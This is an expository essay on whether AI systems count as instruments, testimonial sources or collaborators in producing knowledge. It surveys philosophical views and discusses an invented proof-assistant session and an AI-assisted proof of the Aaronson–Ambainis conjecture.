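# When AI Systems Count as Collaborators in Producing Knowledge, and When They Count as Tools

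## What it means to call an AI a tool or a collaborator

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find things out in mathematics, medicine, teaching and journalism, and they describe the systems' role in different ways. Some call an AI system a tool, or instrument, meaning something a person uses in an inquiry and whose results count as that person's findings, as the images from a telescope count as an astronomer's observations. Others call it a collaborator, meaning a participant in the inquiry whose contributions count as its own and help to shape where the inquiry goes. Philosophers use the word "epistemic" for whatever has to do with knowledge, belief, evidence and understanding, so this kind of collaborator is an epistemic one, unlike a robot that only helps someone hold a plank.

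If we call an AI a tool, the person who used it takes the credit for a discovery and the blame for a mistake, and the main question about the AI is how often it goes wrong. If we call it a collaborator, we can also ask what credit it deserves, whether it can be held responsible for its errors, and whether it knows what it has helped to find.

An inquiry also involves several knowledge-producing roles: proposing a claim, testing it, proving it, judging it and vouching for it to others. *Generative AI User Experience* (2026), a paper on education, lists similar roles (generator, critic, verifier, authority) and treats them as open to renegotiation during the work. An AI might fill one role well and another not at all, so whether it is a collaborator may have no single answer, even within one work session.

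### An invented working session

Suppose a mathematician is trying to prove a theorem and lacks one lemma, an intermediate statement on which the rest of the argument depends. She describes the theorem to an AI system and asks for a suitable lemma. She expects a proof by induction, the method she has been trying for a week. The AI proposes a lemma about the determinant of a matrix she had not thought of building, and gives a page of proof. On her second reading, she notices that the proof divides by a quantity that can be zero. She points this out, and the AI repairs the proof by treating the zero case separately.

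The AI then translates the lemma and its proof into the language of a proof checker, a program that tests every logical step. She reads the translated statement to confirm that it is the lemma she wanted, and the checker accepts the proof. She can follow the repaired argument line by line, though she could not have said beforehand why determinants would be relevant.

Verbs such as "propose" and "repair" describe what text the system produced and when. Philosophers disagree about whether these verbs also describe something like what a human colleague does.

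This session raises three questions that are easy to confuse. One is about attribution, or when people treat an AI as having a role in producing knowledge. The mathematician may tell a friend that "we" found the lemma and then write in her paper that she found it "using" an AI. Her words and those of other users are facts about people, which surveys and experiments can study.

Calling an AI a tool or a collaborator is warranted when good reasons support it. People can err in both directions. A user may take a system for a partner because it writes in the first person and remembers her name, and a laboratory may list as software a system that chose the direction of the whole project. The number of people who call a system a partner does not establish whether they are right.

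Another question is who owns the resulting knowledge. The mathematician alone may know the lemma, she and the AI may know it together, or the knowledge may belong to the community of mathematicians that relies on proof checkers. Ownership and warrant do not always go together. The AI might deserve credit for proposing the lemma while only the mathematician knows that it is true, because proposing a claim is different from knowing it.

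### Epistemic agency

Much of the argument over warrant depends on whether an AI has epistemic agency. An agent, in the usual sense, acts on its surroundings to reach goals, guided by its beliefs about those surroundings. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) accordingly define epistemic agency as the ability to bring about epistemic change in a goal-directed way. They distinguish a narrow sense from a broad one, and credit the distinction to Gunn and Lynch's *The Internet and Epistemic Agency* (2021).

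In the narrow sense, epistemic agency means governing one's own beliefs, which includes forming, questioning and giving them up. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, illustrates it with Claire, who grew up among racists, absorbed their beliefs, and later learns that no scientific evidence supports them. She exercises epistemic agency if she manages to revise her beliefs. The mathematician exercises it on a smaller scale when she withholds belief in the lemma until someone has closed the gap.

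In the broad sense, epistemic agency means changing what other people or a community know, or how they weigh evidence. The mathematician exercises it when she publishes. A thermometer also changes what people know, but it pursues no goal, so it has no epistemic agency in either sense.

An AI system fits the broad sense more easily than the narrow one. In the working session, its output changed what the mathematician knew, and it produced that output while working on a task with an aim. It is much less clear whether the system gave up a belief when it replaced the faulty proof. Marchal and colleagues report that scholars still dispute whether AI systems have epistemic agency in the narrow sense, and they set the dispute aside by defining an epistemic AI agent by what it does. Coeckelbergh says that ascribing epistemic agency to AI is "certainly not obvious" and mentions as grounds for doubt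 that agency may require human-like understanding or intentional action.

Gunn and Lynch describe epistemic agency as a capacity to take *responsibility* for one's own mental states and for what one adds to the wider epistemic environment. This requires more than the ability to cause change, because a system could alter what a whole field believes without being something anyone would hold responsible.

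### Epistemic dependence

Even without AI, much of what people know rests on evidence that only other people have. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considers a person A who has evidence for a claim *p*, and a person B who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig argues that B's belief in *p* is then rational, even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, could not judge its merits and might not understand it. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex culture would have to be called irrational.

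B's reason is nevertheless an odd one. On Hardwig's account it is not evidence for *p*, since the case for *p* is no stronger after B finds out about A than it was before. A chain of such appeals, in which B trusts C and C trusts A, must end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig allows that a critic might call B's reasons evidence, but replies that they would still depend logically on A's.

Experts depend on each other in the same way, and Hardwig's main example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. It reports how often a beam of photons produces charmed particles, which are very short-lived, in a bubble chamber at Stanford. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Roughly 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through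 more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

Hardwig gives two possible answers to the question of who knows the result of such an experiment. Either a person can know something vicariously, without holding the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or no single author knows the result and the authors can say only "We know that *p*". The second answer keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence and understand it, but it makes the knower a group rather than an individual. This ownership question was already hard when every member of the team was human.

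When an AI is part of the chain, it is unclear what counts as ending with "someone who holds the evidence". *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that relying on an AI can differ sharply from relying on a human expert. On its account, relying on an expert is acceptable because someone in the community understands the result, and others can question that person, contest their claims and hold them accountable. Relying on an AI output that no human understands leaves a gap in the community's understanding, even if a good record of reliability may be enough for knowledge. The invented session has no such gap, because the mathematician can follow the proof. The case would be harder if the machine had finished before any human began reading.

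### The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

A case close to that came in November 2026. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, describes the input as a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. An ordinary computer opens one box per query. A quantum query can act on many boxes at once, though it does not reveal everything inside them. For some problems the quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries, but in the famous examples the input is guaranteed to contain a rare pattern, such as a repetition. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to show that quantum computers have no such advantage for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

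They reduced this to a statement about polynomials. The influence of a bit on a polynomial is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. An example comes from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence: in 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, the fourth bit has influence 0.25, and no other bit has more than 0.02. The conjecture holds that some bit always matters to a certain degree, however many bits there are. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proves that if a polynomial *p* of degree at most *d* takes values between 0 and 1 and has variance at least ε, then for some bit *i*

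Inf*ᵢ*(*p*) ≥ (ε/*d*)⁷.

After *T* queries, a quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate it on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and fixing its value until the polynomial hardly varies.

David Turturean of Physical Superintelligence (PSI) scoped the problem, developed a harness (the software in which many copies of a model work together) and ran it with a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic. The copies searched the literature, proposed ideas, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. According to Turturean's timeline, they first brought in older inequalities by David Reimer and others. They then set themselves the goal of extending these to "fractional certificates", which are weights on a function's input bits that limit how much its value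 can change when those bits flip. They proved the first main statement they proposed only after proving two that they proposed later.

A complete proof existed during the third day, with an exponent of 22 instead of the final theorem's 7. The timeline shows no human involvement between the start of the run and that proof. The copies lowered the exponent to 11 and then 7 after someone asked them to push on open problems using their intermediate results. Turturean afterwards prompted a copy of the model to draft the paper, reviewed and edited the draft, and takes responsibility for its correctness.

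Lean, a proof assistant, then accepted the original proof and both improvements. Its kernel, a core program, tests each step regardless of who or what wrote it, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. This checking was worthwhile because an attempted proof in 2019 had turned out to be wrong.

Human readers then worked to understand the argument. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, did so partly with the help of Anthropic's public models. They rewrote the argument around four main steps and tied each to earlier mathematics, accepting weaker exponents to make it clearer. Their exposition is dated November 10, four days after PSI's announcement. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026), dated the same day, takes a special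 case of one inequality from the new proof and derives the result about queries from it by a different method. This is decent evidence that some people had understood at least part of the proof, since they could use a piece of it elsewhere.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he has not yet understood the proof, but believes it because there is a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone over the argument and understood it. He adds that he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. His trust in the experts fits Hardwig's formula almost exactly, with Aaronson as B. The Lean certificate is harder to place, but it looks more like a reading from a device than a colleague's word.

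Accounts differ on who found the proof. Turturean discloses that AI models produced the mathematical statements. Blanc and colleagues write that Turturean discovered the proof "using a research system", in combination with the model. PSI writes in its announcement that the system "found a proof" and, a few paragraphs later, that "we found the proof with a research system". Swayne's headline uses the term "AI-Assisted", while Aaronson credits AI in his title and ends by congratulating Turturean, his colleague Jim Halverson, the company "and of course" Claude, Anthropic's model. None of them disputes what happened during the run, so they differ in how they assign credit. It is harder to say which description is warranted, and Aaronson notes that he does not know how much the harness contributed compared with the model.

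Four views of what an AI is in cases like these compete in the literature:

- An AI system is an instrument that people read, as they read a thermometer, and what they find with it is their own finding.
- An AI system is a source whose word a person can take, as one takes the word of a witness or an expert.
- An AI system can be a partner in joint inquiry, pursuing a question together with a person while each adjusts to the other.
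- An AI system can be part of a larger knower, so that what knows the result is the person and the AI together.

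## The view that AI systems are instruments

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues that people should not describe their work with AI as collaboration, just as nobody speaks of a surgeon collaborating with a scalpel. By December 2022, Google Scholar listed more than 2,250 papers containing the phrase "human-AI collaboration". Sarkar writes that an AI would have to behave like a human collaborator in all important respects to count as one, and that current AI almost certainly does not.

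People who hold the instrument view see an AI system as something that some people build for a purpose and others use for a task. They hold that a person chooses the question, judges the answer and puts their name to the result, and that the system does none of these things on its own account. They can accept that AI systems are powerful, because a radio telescope is also an instrument and detects what no eye can.

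### Technology made for inquiry

Ramón Alvarado, a philosopher of technology, argues that not every object that helps an inquiry along is an instrument of inquiry. Otherwise the laboratory coffee maker would count, because it keeps the researchers awake. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (Alvarado, 2022) describes AI as technology designed "exclusively and intrinsically" to enhance our capacities as knowers. The published version uses "primarily" instead, which is easier to defend now that people also use AI systems for company and amusement.

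The account is based on what a technology is for, what it works on and how it works. A carburetor mixes fuel and oxygen by moving valves so that an engine can run. AI systems are designed for settings such as inquiry, and they manipulate epistemic content such as data through epistemic operations such as prediction and analysis. A drug may be just as important to a hospital, but it is designed for care and works on the body chemically. Alvarado thinks AI is unusual, even among epistemic technologies, in being epistemic in all three respects.

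Alvarado uses the word "epistemic" to describe what prediction and analysis are designed to achieve, although these operations can sound like a colleague's work. The word does not imply that a system has beliefs or that it succeeds. A language model that prints a false proof is still an epistemic technology, just as a broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew, and printing a correct proof does not make it something else. He argues that if people trust such a system at all, they should trust it only as a means to knowledge, not as they trust a friend. He leaves open whether AI deserves even that limited trust.

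This shows that a machine can do epistemic work and remain a machine, but not that it is only an instrument. Alvarado allows in a note that such artifacts may themselves be epistemic agents. Nobody disputes that AI systems are artifacts, so the case against calling them collaborators has to rest on something else about them.

### What the word "collaboration" assumes

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, start from the word itself. Their argument has roughly five steps:

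1. Collaborators are, or behave as if they are, of similar status: two agents capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility.
2. An AI system is a designed commercial product. It may have a good deal of freedom over means, but at least one human always chooses its ends.
3. The system therefore lacks the standing of a collaborator, and the word misdescribes it.
4. The people who choose its ends may have different interests from the people who work with it. Most AI "co-workers" will belong to the employer, which makes them an extension of capital and not of labor.
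5. Calling the system a co-worker hides those people and their interests, and so conflicts with transparency and perhaps with respect for human dignity.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture fits the second step well. Turturean chose the conjecture, and the copies of the model chose how to approach it. But the line between means and ends depends on how the instruction is worded. If someone told a system only to do worthwhile mathematics, nearly every interesting choice would count as a choice of means.

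The first step is harder to accept as it stands. A doctoral student and a supervisor collaborate even though they differ in standing and the supervisor often picks the problem. Evans, Robbins and Bryson could reply that the student is capable of choosing ends and bearing responsibility, even when someone else has made the choice. The argument would then depend on what AI systems are capable of, which may change. The phrase "or behave as if they are" also allows for a system that behaves well enough.

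The last two steps do not depend on the first three. Even an AI that met every condition for partnership could belong to an employer whose interests differ from the staff's, and friendly language could still hide that difference.

Sarkar worries about a different group of hidden people, those who label training data. With a program such as Photoshop, the programmers get paid and credited for the software, and the designer for the picture. Most AI systems also depend on data labelers, and Sarkar cites a *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for work on ChatGPT's toxicity filters. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) likewise describes AI as reliant on human labor throughout its life cycle. Sarkar concludes that "human-AI collaboration" is a remote and disguised form of collaboration among humans. Calling AI a tool doesn't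 reveal these workers either, since few people think about who made their tools, but it at least avoids giving the workers' credit to the machine.

### Libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also look for the people behind the machine, but they mainly ask what kind of thing a large model is. A language model estimates the probabilities of long sequences of words from an enormous body of human writing, and generates text from that estimate. The estimate is a "lossy" summary of the writing, meaning that it leaves out detail that can't be recovered from it. A market price is also lossy. It compresses what many producers and buyers know, and a shopper can act on it without knowing any of that.

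Farrell and colleagues group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways of using information that other people have gathered. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants. Cosma Shalizi, one of those colleagues, wrote in April 2025 that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

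Farrell and colleagues contrast these technologies with intelligent agents, which act on a changing world, revise their models of it and devise new goals. They suggest that people confuse the two because large social systems are hard to think about, and because people have always passed on information through invented characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) restate the view in *AI as social technology* and call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

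The 2025 paper's claim that all existing AI systems are very far from the human capacities it lists is now dated. About twenty months later, copies of a language model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, setting their own intermediate goals along the way. No one had written the proof down before, so "retrieval" is a poor word for what they did.

The comparison with markets is stronger. No single trader knows the price before trading settles it, so a social technology can produce results that none of its contributors had. Farrell and colleagues themselves expect large models to help find patterns that no individual human can see. The new proof built on older inequalities, as one might expect from either machinery for recombining a literature or a good mathematician, so the case gives little reason to prefer one description over the other.

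The library comparison is also awkward for the instrument view. Readers in a library usually find claims made by other people, and they may believe a claim because of who wrote it. If a model resembles a library, its users may be taking someone's word for something rather than reading a measurement off an instrument.

### How people come to believe an instrument

A belief is instrument-based when someone forms it by reading the output of a device. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains what justifies such beliefs, using the Geiger counter as one example. The counter holds an inert gas under high voltage. When radiation passes through, it frees an electron, which frees more electrons, until there is enough charge to detect. Someone using the counter is justified in believing its output because there is good reason to think that radiation causes the signal.

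A person can rely on an instrument without knowing how it works. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. They could rely on these tools because they had learned from experience under what conditions the results were consistent.

Other instruments carry out a procedure, as when a computer simulation approximates the solutions to a set of equations. Their output is not produced by something in the outside world acting on them, so according to Duede, users must know which principles the procedure implements and where those principles apply.

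Before people rely on an instrument to measure something unknown, they usually calibrate it by checking that it reproduces what they already know. A new spectrometer, for example, should give the right spectrum for a familiar substance. Calibration also helps to establish the range over which an instrument works, since a thermometer made for fevers can't measure the temperature of an oven. Users also need to detect faults, and one way is to compare instruments of different design, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains, they have different systematic errors and are unlikely to agree by accident.

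The two devices in the invented working session perform very differently on these tests. The proof checker does well. People can calibrate it on theorems they know and on proofs they have deliberately broken, and its range is whatever its formal language can express. The most likely fault is that the formal statement differs from the intended one, and the mathematician checked for this by reading the formal statement.

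The language model that suggested the lemma does badly, because the mathematician had no record of how often it gives good lemmas for theorems like hers, and it gave no warning that its first proof divided by a quantity that can be zero. Her belief in the lemma is still well supported, because it does not rest on the model's reliability. Duede makes the same point about deep learning, the method behind today's language models: when people can verify an output independently, their knowledge does not depend on seeing how the system reached it.

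She used the model somewhat like a metal detector, which indicates where to dig, while the person digging makes the find. The instrument view's answer that the knowledge belongs to her is therefore plausible. The view explains less about the idea of using determinants, because a metal detector responds to metal by design, but nobody had designed the model to suggest determinants for this theorem.

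### An instrument that gives reasons

When the mathematician in the session pointed out the division by zero, the system changed the proof in the right place, whereas nobody can correct a thermometer by explaining its mistake. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a paper on education, bases an objection to the instrument view on differences of this kind. A statistical package executes a specified algorithm and its user accepts or rejects the result, while a language model constructs arguments that nobody programmed and that its user has to evaluate. The paper grants that tools and partners lie on a continuum, but places generative AI far from statistical software on it.

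Sarkar anticipates the objection "What hammer could do that?" and answers that humans are proud of whatever resembles their own intelligence, and that academics, companies and the media all gain from treating AI as more than a tool. This may well explain why the objection is popular, but it does not show that the objection is wrong.

A better reply is that the mathematician can check the reasons herself. A proof's validity does not depend on what produced it, and once she has checked each line, she has the evidence herself. The reasons therefore leave her less dependent on the system than an answer alone would. Textbooks also contain reasons written in sentences, and people do not call them colleagues, although a textbook, unlike an AI system, cannot respond when a reader finds an error.

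The reply is unconvincing when the user cannot check the reasons the model gives. Suppose a patient asks a model about a rare disease and believes the answer because the explanation sounds sensible. The patient is then taking the explanation as an assurance, and needs some ground for thinking that good reasons lie behind it. Duede notes that an expert's reliability depends on the expert having good reasons, while an instrument's does not. The patient is treating the model more like an expert than like a thermometer, and calibration alone cannot justify that.

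### An instrument without a stated range

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can state in advance the range in which a general model is reliable. Developers test a model on examples left out of its training, and a good score is evidence about similar cases. Duede argues that this is not enough, because models with equally good scores can behave very differently in use, and because events that would count as freak cases in a test are fairly common in many fields. Scientists also can't inspect the model to find out which rules it has learned. Duede was writing about deep learning in science in 2022, and the problem is presumably worse for a model that people can ask about anything.

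Farrell and Shalizi, who oppose the partner view, concede much of this. Training a model to do well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and users may get no signal that the model is in one. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cites evidence that models' judgments shift with seemingly irrelevant features of the context and show demographic biases. It examines when someone may act on a recommendation if the right answer is unavailable and ordinary calibration is therefore impossible.

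One response is that people rely on many things they do not understand. The philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) defends a related position, computational reliabilism, which holds that people can gain knowledge from a reliable computation even when nobody can follow it in full. But the uses of a general model vary far more than aspirin tablets do, so a good record in one use may not carry over to another. Alvarado adds that a doctor consulting a radiologist would be less willing than a patient taking advice to accept a conclusion with no account of the reasoning. For computer simulations, Symons and Alvarado argue in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019) that trust should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and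 established theory. General models probably do not have enough established theory behind them, however good the evidence about a particular use.

A defender can also accept all this and deny that it bears on what AI systems are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes, in presenting Alvarado's view of simulations, that new instruments go through a long period of refinement during which their fitness is unclear. They are still instruments even when we don't know the range over which they work. This seems right, and it means that the objection counts against trusting an AI system's output but not against classifying the system as an instrument. This is compatible with Duede's conclusion that belief in the reliability of deep learning can be justified, but in a new way that reduces neither to our reasons for relying on instruments nor to our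 reasons for relying on experts.

The most useful reply is to treat the model and the checks around it together as the instrument. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that the quality of AI-assisted work depends on the surrounding practice, including documentary evidence, procedural checks, explicit uncertainty and people who are accountable for decisions. Nobody knew beforehand how reliable Anthropic's model would be on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but the model combined with the proof checker Lean had a fairly clear range. It covered statements that people could formalize correctly, and Lean would reject a bad proof. This helps only to the extent that the model's output can be checked. A doctor who asks the same model which of two drugs suits an unusual patient has no proof checker for the answer.

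### AI as infrastructure

Some researchers think that both "tool" and "partner" focus too narrowly on one user and one system. In *Beyond Tools*, Chen (2025) proposes that generative AI in education is epistemic infrastructure, meaning the systems and practices through which people create, check and share knowledge. Weather forecasting, for example, combines instruments, models and organizations, and it lets people form beliefs suited to where they live, so that three inches of snow means something different in Minneapolis than in Seattle. Social media platforms are also epistemic infrastructure, but their owners optimize them to capture attention.

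*How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) reserves the word "infrastructure" for systems that a society widely depends on, that have long been part of its practices, and that influence what people can do and judge. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) emphasizes that such systems automate judgments of relevance, so part of the sorting happens before a person starts to think. Chen cites Google's AI summaries, which let users skip the work of gathering sources and weighing their credibility. Chen also analyzed the design of two AI systems widely used in schools and concluded that they gave teachers' skilled judgment too little support and might encourage bad habits. An analysis of design is weak evidence about what happens to teachers over time.

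The proposal conflicts with the instrument view less than it first appears to, because infrastructure can be built out of instruments, as a national weather service is built partly out of thermometers. But the proposal identifies risks that a careful user can miss. The mathematician can test the lemma the system gave her, but not the ones it never suggested. Widespread dependence on a few models also makes it harder to detect faults by comparing instruments, because their agreement is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share an error. If she, her referee and her editor all consult the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and they may not know that the others used it.

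## The view that AI systems are sources whose word can be taken

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for a claim that someone makes to others, who may believe it on that person's word. People know their own date of birth from testimony, as well as most of what they know about history. Some philosophers think AI systems can be a similar source of knowledge. On their view, a chatbot is more than an instrument because users believe the content of its answers, as a patient might after asking about a rare disease. Being believed does not make the chatbot a partner, since people also take the word of witnesses and doctors without collaborating with them.

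Many users already behave as if this view were right. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) uses the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell people things, and objects such as thermometers, from which people only glean information. Users argue with chatbots, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get frustrated when an answer is evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. Petruzella grants that the evidence is partly introspective, and notes that companies encourage this behavior by designing chatbots to apologize and converse.

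The habit also has limits. People who accept a chatbot's answer about a legal precedent usually dismiss its output about its own feelings, which Petruzella considers inconsistent. It may be less inconsistent than it looks, because anyone can look up the precedent, while developers' training shapes what a system outputs about itself and there is no independent record to check that output against. These are facts about when people treat AI systems as sources whose word can be taken, but most philosophers of testimony have said that treating them this way is unwarranted.

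### Why philosophers have not counted machines as testifiers

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the refusal to count AI output as testimony rests on three assumptions: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust.

The assumption about intention is the weakest. People learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death and not written to inform readers. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey therefore counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or if a hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information. Chatbot output would seem to meet this definition, but Lackey separately requires that the testifier be a person.

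Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow 2025) develops a similar idea, arguing that machines cannot answer for their outputs. Many philosophers follow Annette Baier in holding that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. Someone who "trusts" a bridge is relying on the bridge and trusting the people who built and maintain it.

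Freiman accepts that AI systems lack all three features, but points out that people acquire beliefs from them anyway and that the theory has no place for these beliefs. In earlier work Freiman proposed a third category, technology-based belief. Such a belief resembles an instrument-based one in having a non-human origin, and a testimony-based one in having content that arrives in natural language. The 2024 paper goes on to define "AI-testimony" by three conditions:

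- The output states a proposition, or people can infer one from it, as drivers infer "clear the way" from a siren.
- An AI generated the proposition and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved. A defibrillator playing a recorded order to attach the pads does not qualify. Neither does a phone reading out a text message from one's brother, because the brother chose the words.
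- The hearer experiences the output much as they would experience the same claim from a human. This is a matter of degree, and a talking humanoid robot meets the condition more fully than a chat window.

Responsibility for the claim falls on the people and institutions behind the system. Freiman leaves open how to divide it among so many hands.

The definition is hard to apply to borderline cases. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, imagines a student who generates several essays on the fall of the Soviet Union, picks one and submits it. The professor sees that a language model wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media from it. The professor clearly seems to have learned from an AI's output, but the case may not meet the definition because a human selected the essay.

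I think there is a bigger problem in how the definition treats knowledge.

Freiman says that a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony when the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, this would count a lucky guess as knowledge, because the definition doesn't require the system to be reliable. Freiman probably meant to identify a kind of source, not to say when to believe it, but a patient deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know when to believe the source.

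### Fake testimony

In *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that the outputs of Siri or ChatGPT are fake testimony, because they achieve what their human creators intend by mimicking an intentional act of communication when no such act takes place. She had already used the phrase "fake testimony" in 2015 for automated train announcements.

People can still have reason to believe testimony that is called fake. In a 2015 passage that Freiman quotes, Fricker wrote that a passenger who learns that a machine produces the announcements keeps the same basis for believing them. She and Freiman disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, because both deny that the machine testifies and both allow that people can learn from it.

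The concession applies less clearly to chatbots than to railway stations. Railway staff entered the 4:10 departure in the timetable and want passengers to know about it, but nobody entered or checked the chatbot's sentence about the rare disease. The developers wanted the chatbot to give useful answers in general, which is a much weaker reason to believe any particular answer.

One could reply that the people who wrote the training text are behind the sentence. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) accepts part of this. It argues that a language model inherits traces of human testimony but not a testifier's standing, because the model does not take responsibility for anything. The paper also predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice more consistently than particulars such as who made a claim, where it came from and what would count against it.

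A court case in Minnesota fits the prediction. The state's attorney general submitted a declaration on the dangers of AI and deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who had drafted it with the help of a language model. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and misattributed a third, and that the court excluded his testimony. The model had reproduced the format of a citation without referring to an actual article. One case does not test the prediction, but it shows that an expert on misleading technology can trust a model's output too readily.

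### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, proposes looking at what the user does with the output instead of asking whether the AI is a testifier. Users who take an answer at face value form a belief by regarding the AI as a testifier, while those who treat the answer as a sign and work out from it what to believe regard the AI as an instrument.

People occasionally draw conclusions from what someone says without taking their word for it. In a well-known and possibly untrue story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend stocks shortly before the crash of 1929 and concluded that it was time to sell. Iizuka's main example with AI is translation. ChatGPT sometimes translated the philosophical term "reliabilism" into the wrong Japanese word, but a user who knew its usual mistakes could substitute the right one. People do the same when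 they read a clock they have deliberately set ten minutes fast. The source can be inaccurate, as long as its errors are consistent and the user knows what they are.

Using people like this is somewhat disrespectful, and asking them the same question twenty times is rude. Neither concern is much of an obstacle with a chatbot, and millions of users can share what they learn about its quirks. But developers often replace their models, and the next model may have different quirks.

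For answers taken at face value, Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true. Let *b* be the probability that the user judges it correctly, which means believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a belief formed in this way is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the user's resulting beliefs are true. A mediocre source can therefore be useful to a user who judges well. But if the user does no better than a coin toss (*b* = 0.5), the formula reduces to *a*, so only 60% of the beliefs are true. The mathematician judging a lemma is near the first case, and the patient is probably near the second.

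Iizuka does not claim that real users filter well. People learn to spot unreliable speakers by dealing with other people, and nobody knows whether an AI's false outputs show similar signs.

### Reasoning as if the AI were a testifier

Bell doubts that new categories such as AI-testimony do much to answer practical questions. Bell suggests modeling AI systems as testifiers, without asserting that they are testifiers, much as a physicist might model a gas as a collection of billiard balls. We ask what we would conclude about a human expert, and carry the conclusion over to the AI if three conditions hold, which Bell adapts from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse:

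1. The expert and the AI share some observable features.
2. In the expert's case, those features cause or ground the property we care about, such as being someone to whom a layperson should defer.
3. We know of no difference between the two that would break this connection.

Bell concludes that a layperson who gets conflicting answers from two AI systems should judge them as people judge human experts who disagree, by looking at track records, what other experts think, and possible bias. These help show how likely a source is to be right, even if the source has no intentions. This seems right for track records, but agreement counts for less among models that may share errors.

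Bell's worked example is Amber Ross's argument about opaque AI in morally sensitive work such as medical diagnosis. Ross adapts Hardwig's account of deference to experts into three minimum conditions for deferring to AI. These are that neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required, that transparent models could not practically do it, and that nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

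Bell considers a simpler version of the first condition, which requires only that no person or transparent model has done the task. This version would excuse someone who defers to an AI on a question they could easily have checked. To fix this, Bell returns to the human case, looks for what else makes deference appropriate there, and adds it to the account of deference to AI.

The method works less well for questions about how an AI is built. Bell asks, for example, what characteristics a language model must have for its outputs to justify anyone's beliefs. The answer may depend on details of training that have no human counterpart. This limitation matters because those details also affect whether a good record on past questions will carry over to new ones.

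### Artificial epistemic authorities

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed to judge a subject than we are that we have reason to defer to it. The usual definition requires an authority to have superior knowledge or ability and to share it by testifying, which seems to exclude AI. Rico Hauswald has proposed a broader definition, under which an AI with no beliefs could qualify. As Bell summarizes it, an authority is anything that indicates the truth of a proposition strongly enough that a person should adopt the attitude it suggests.

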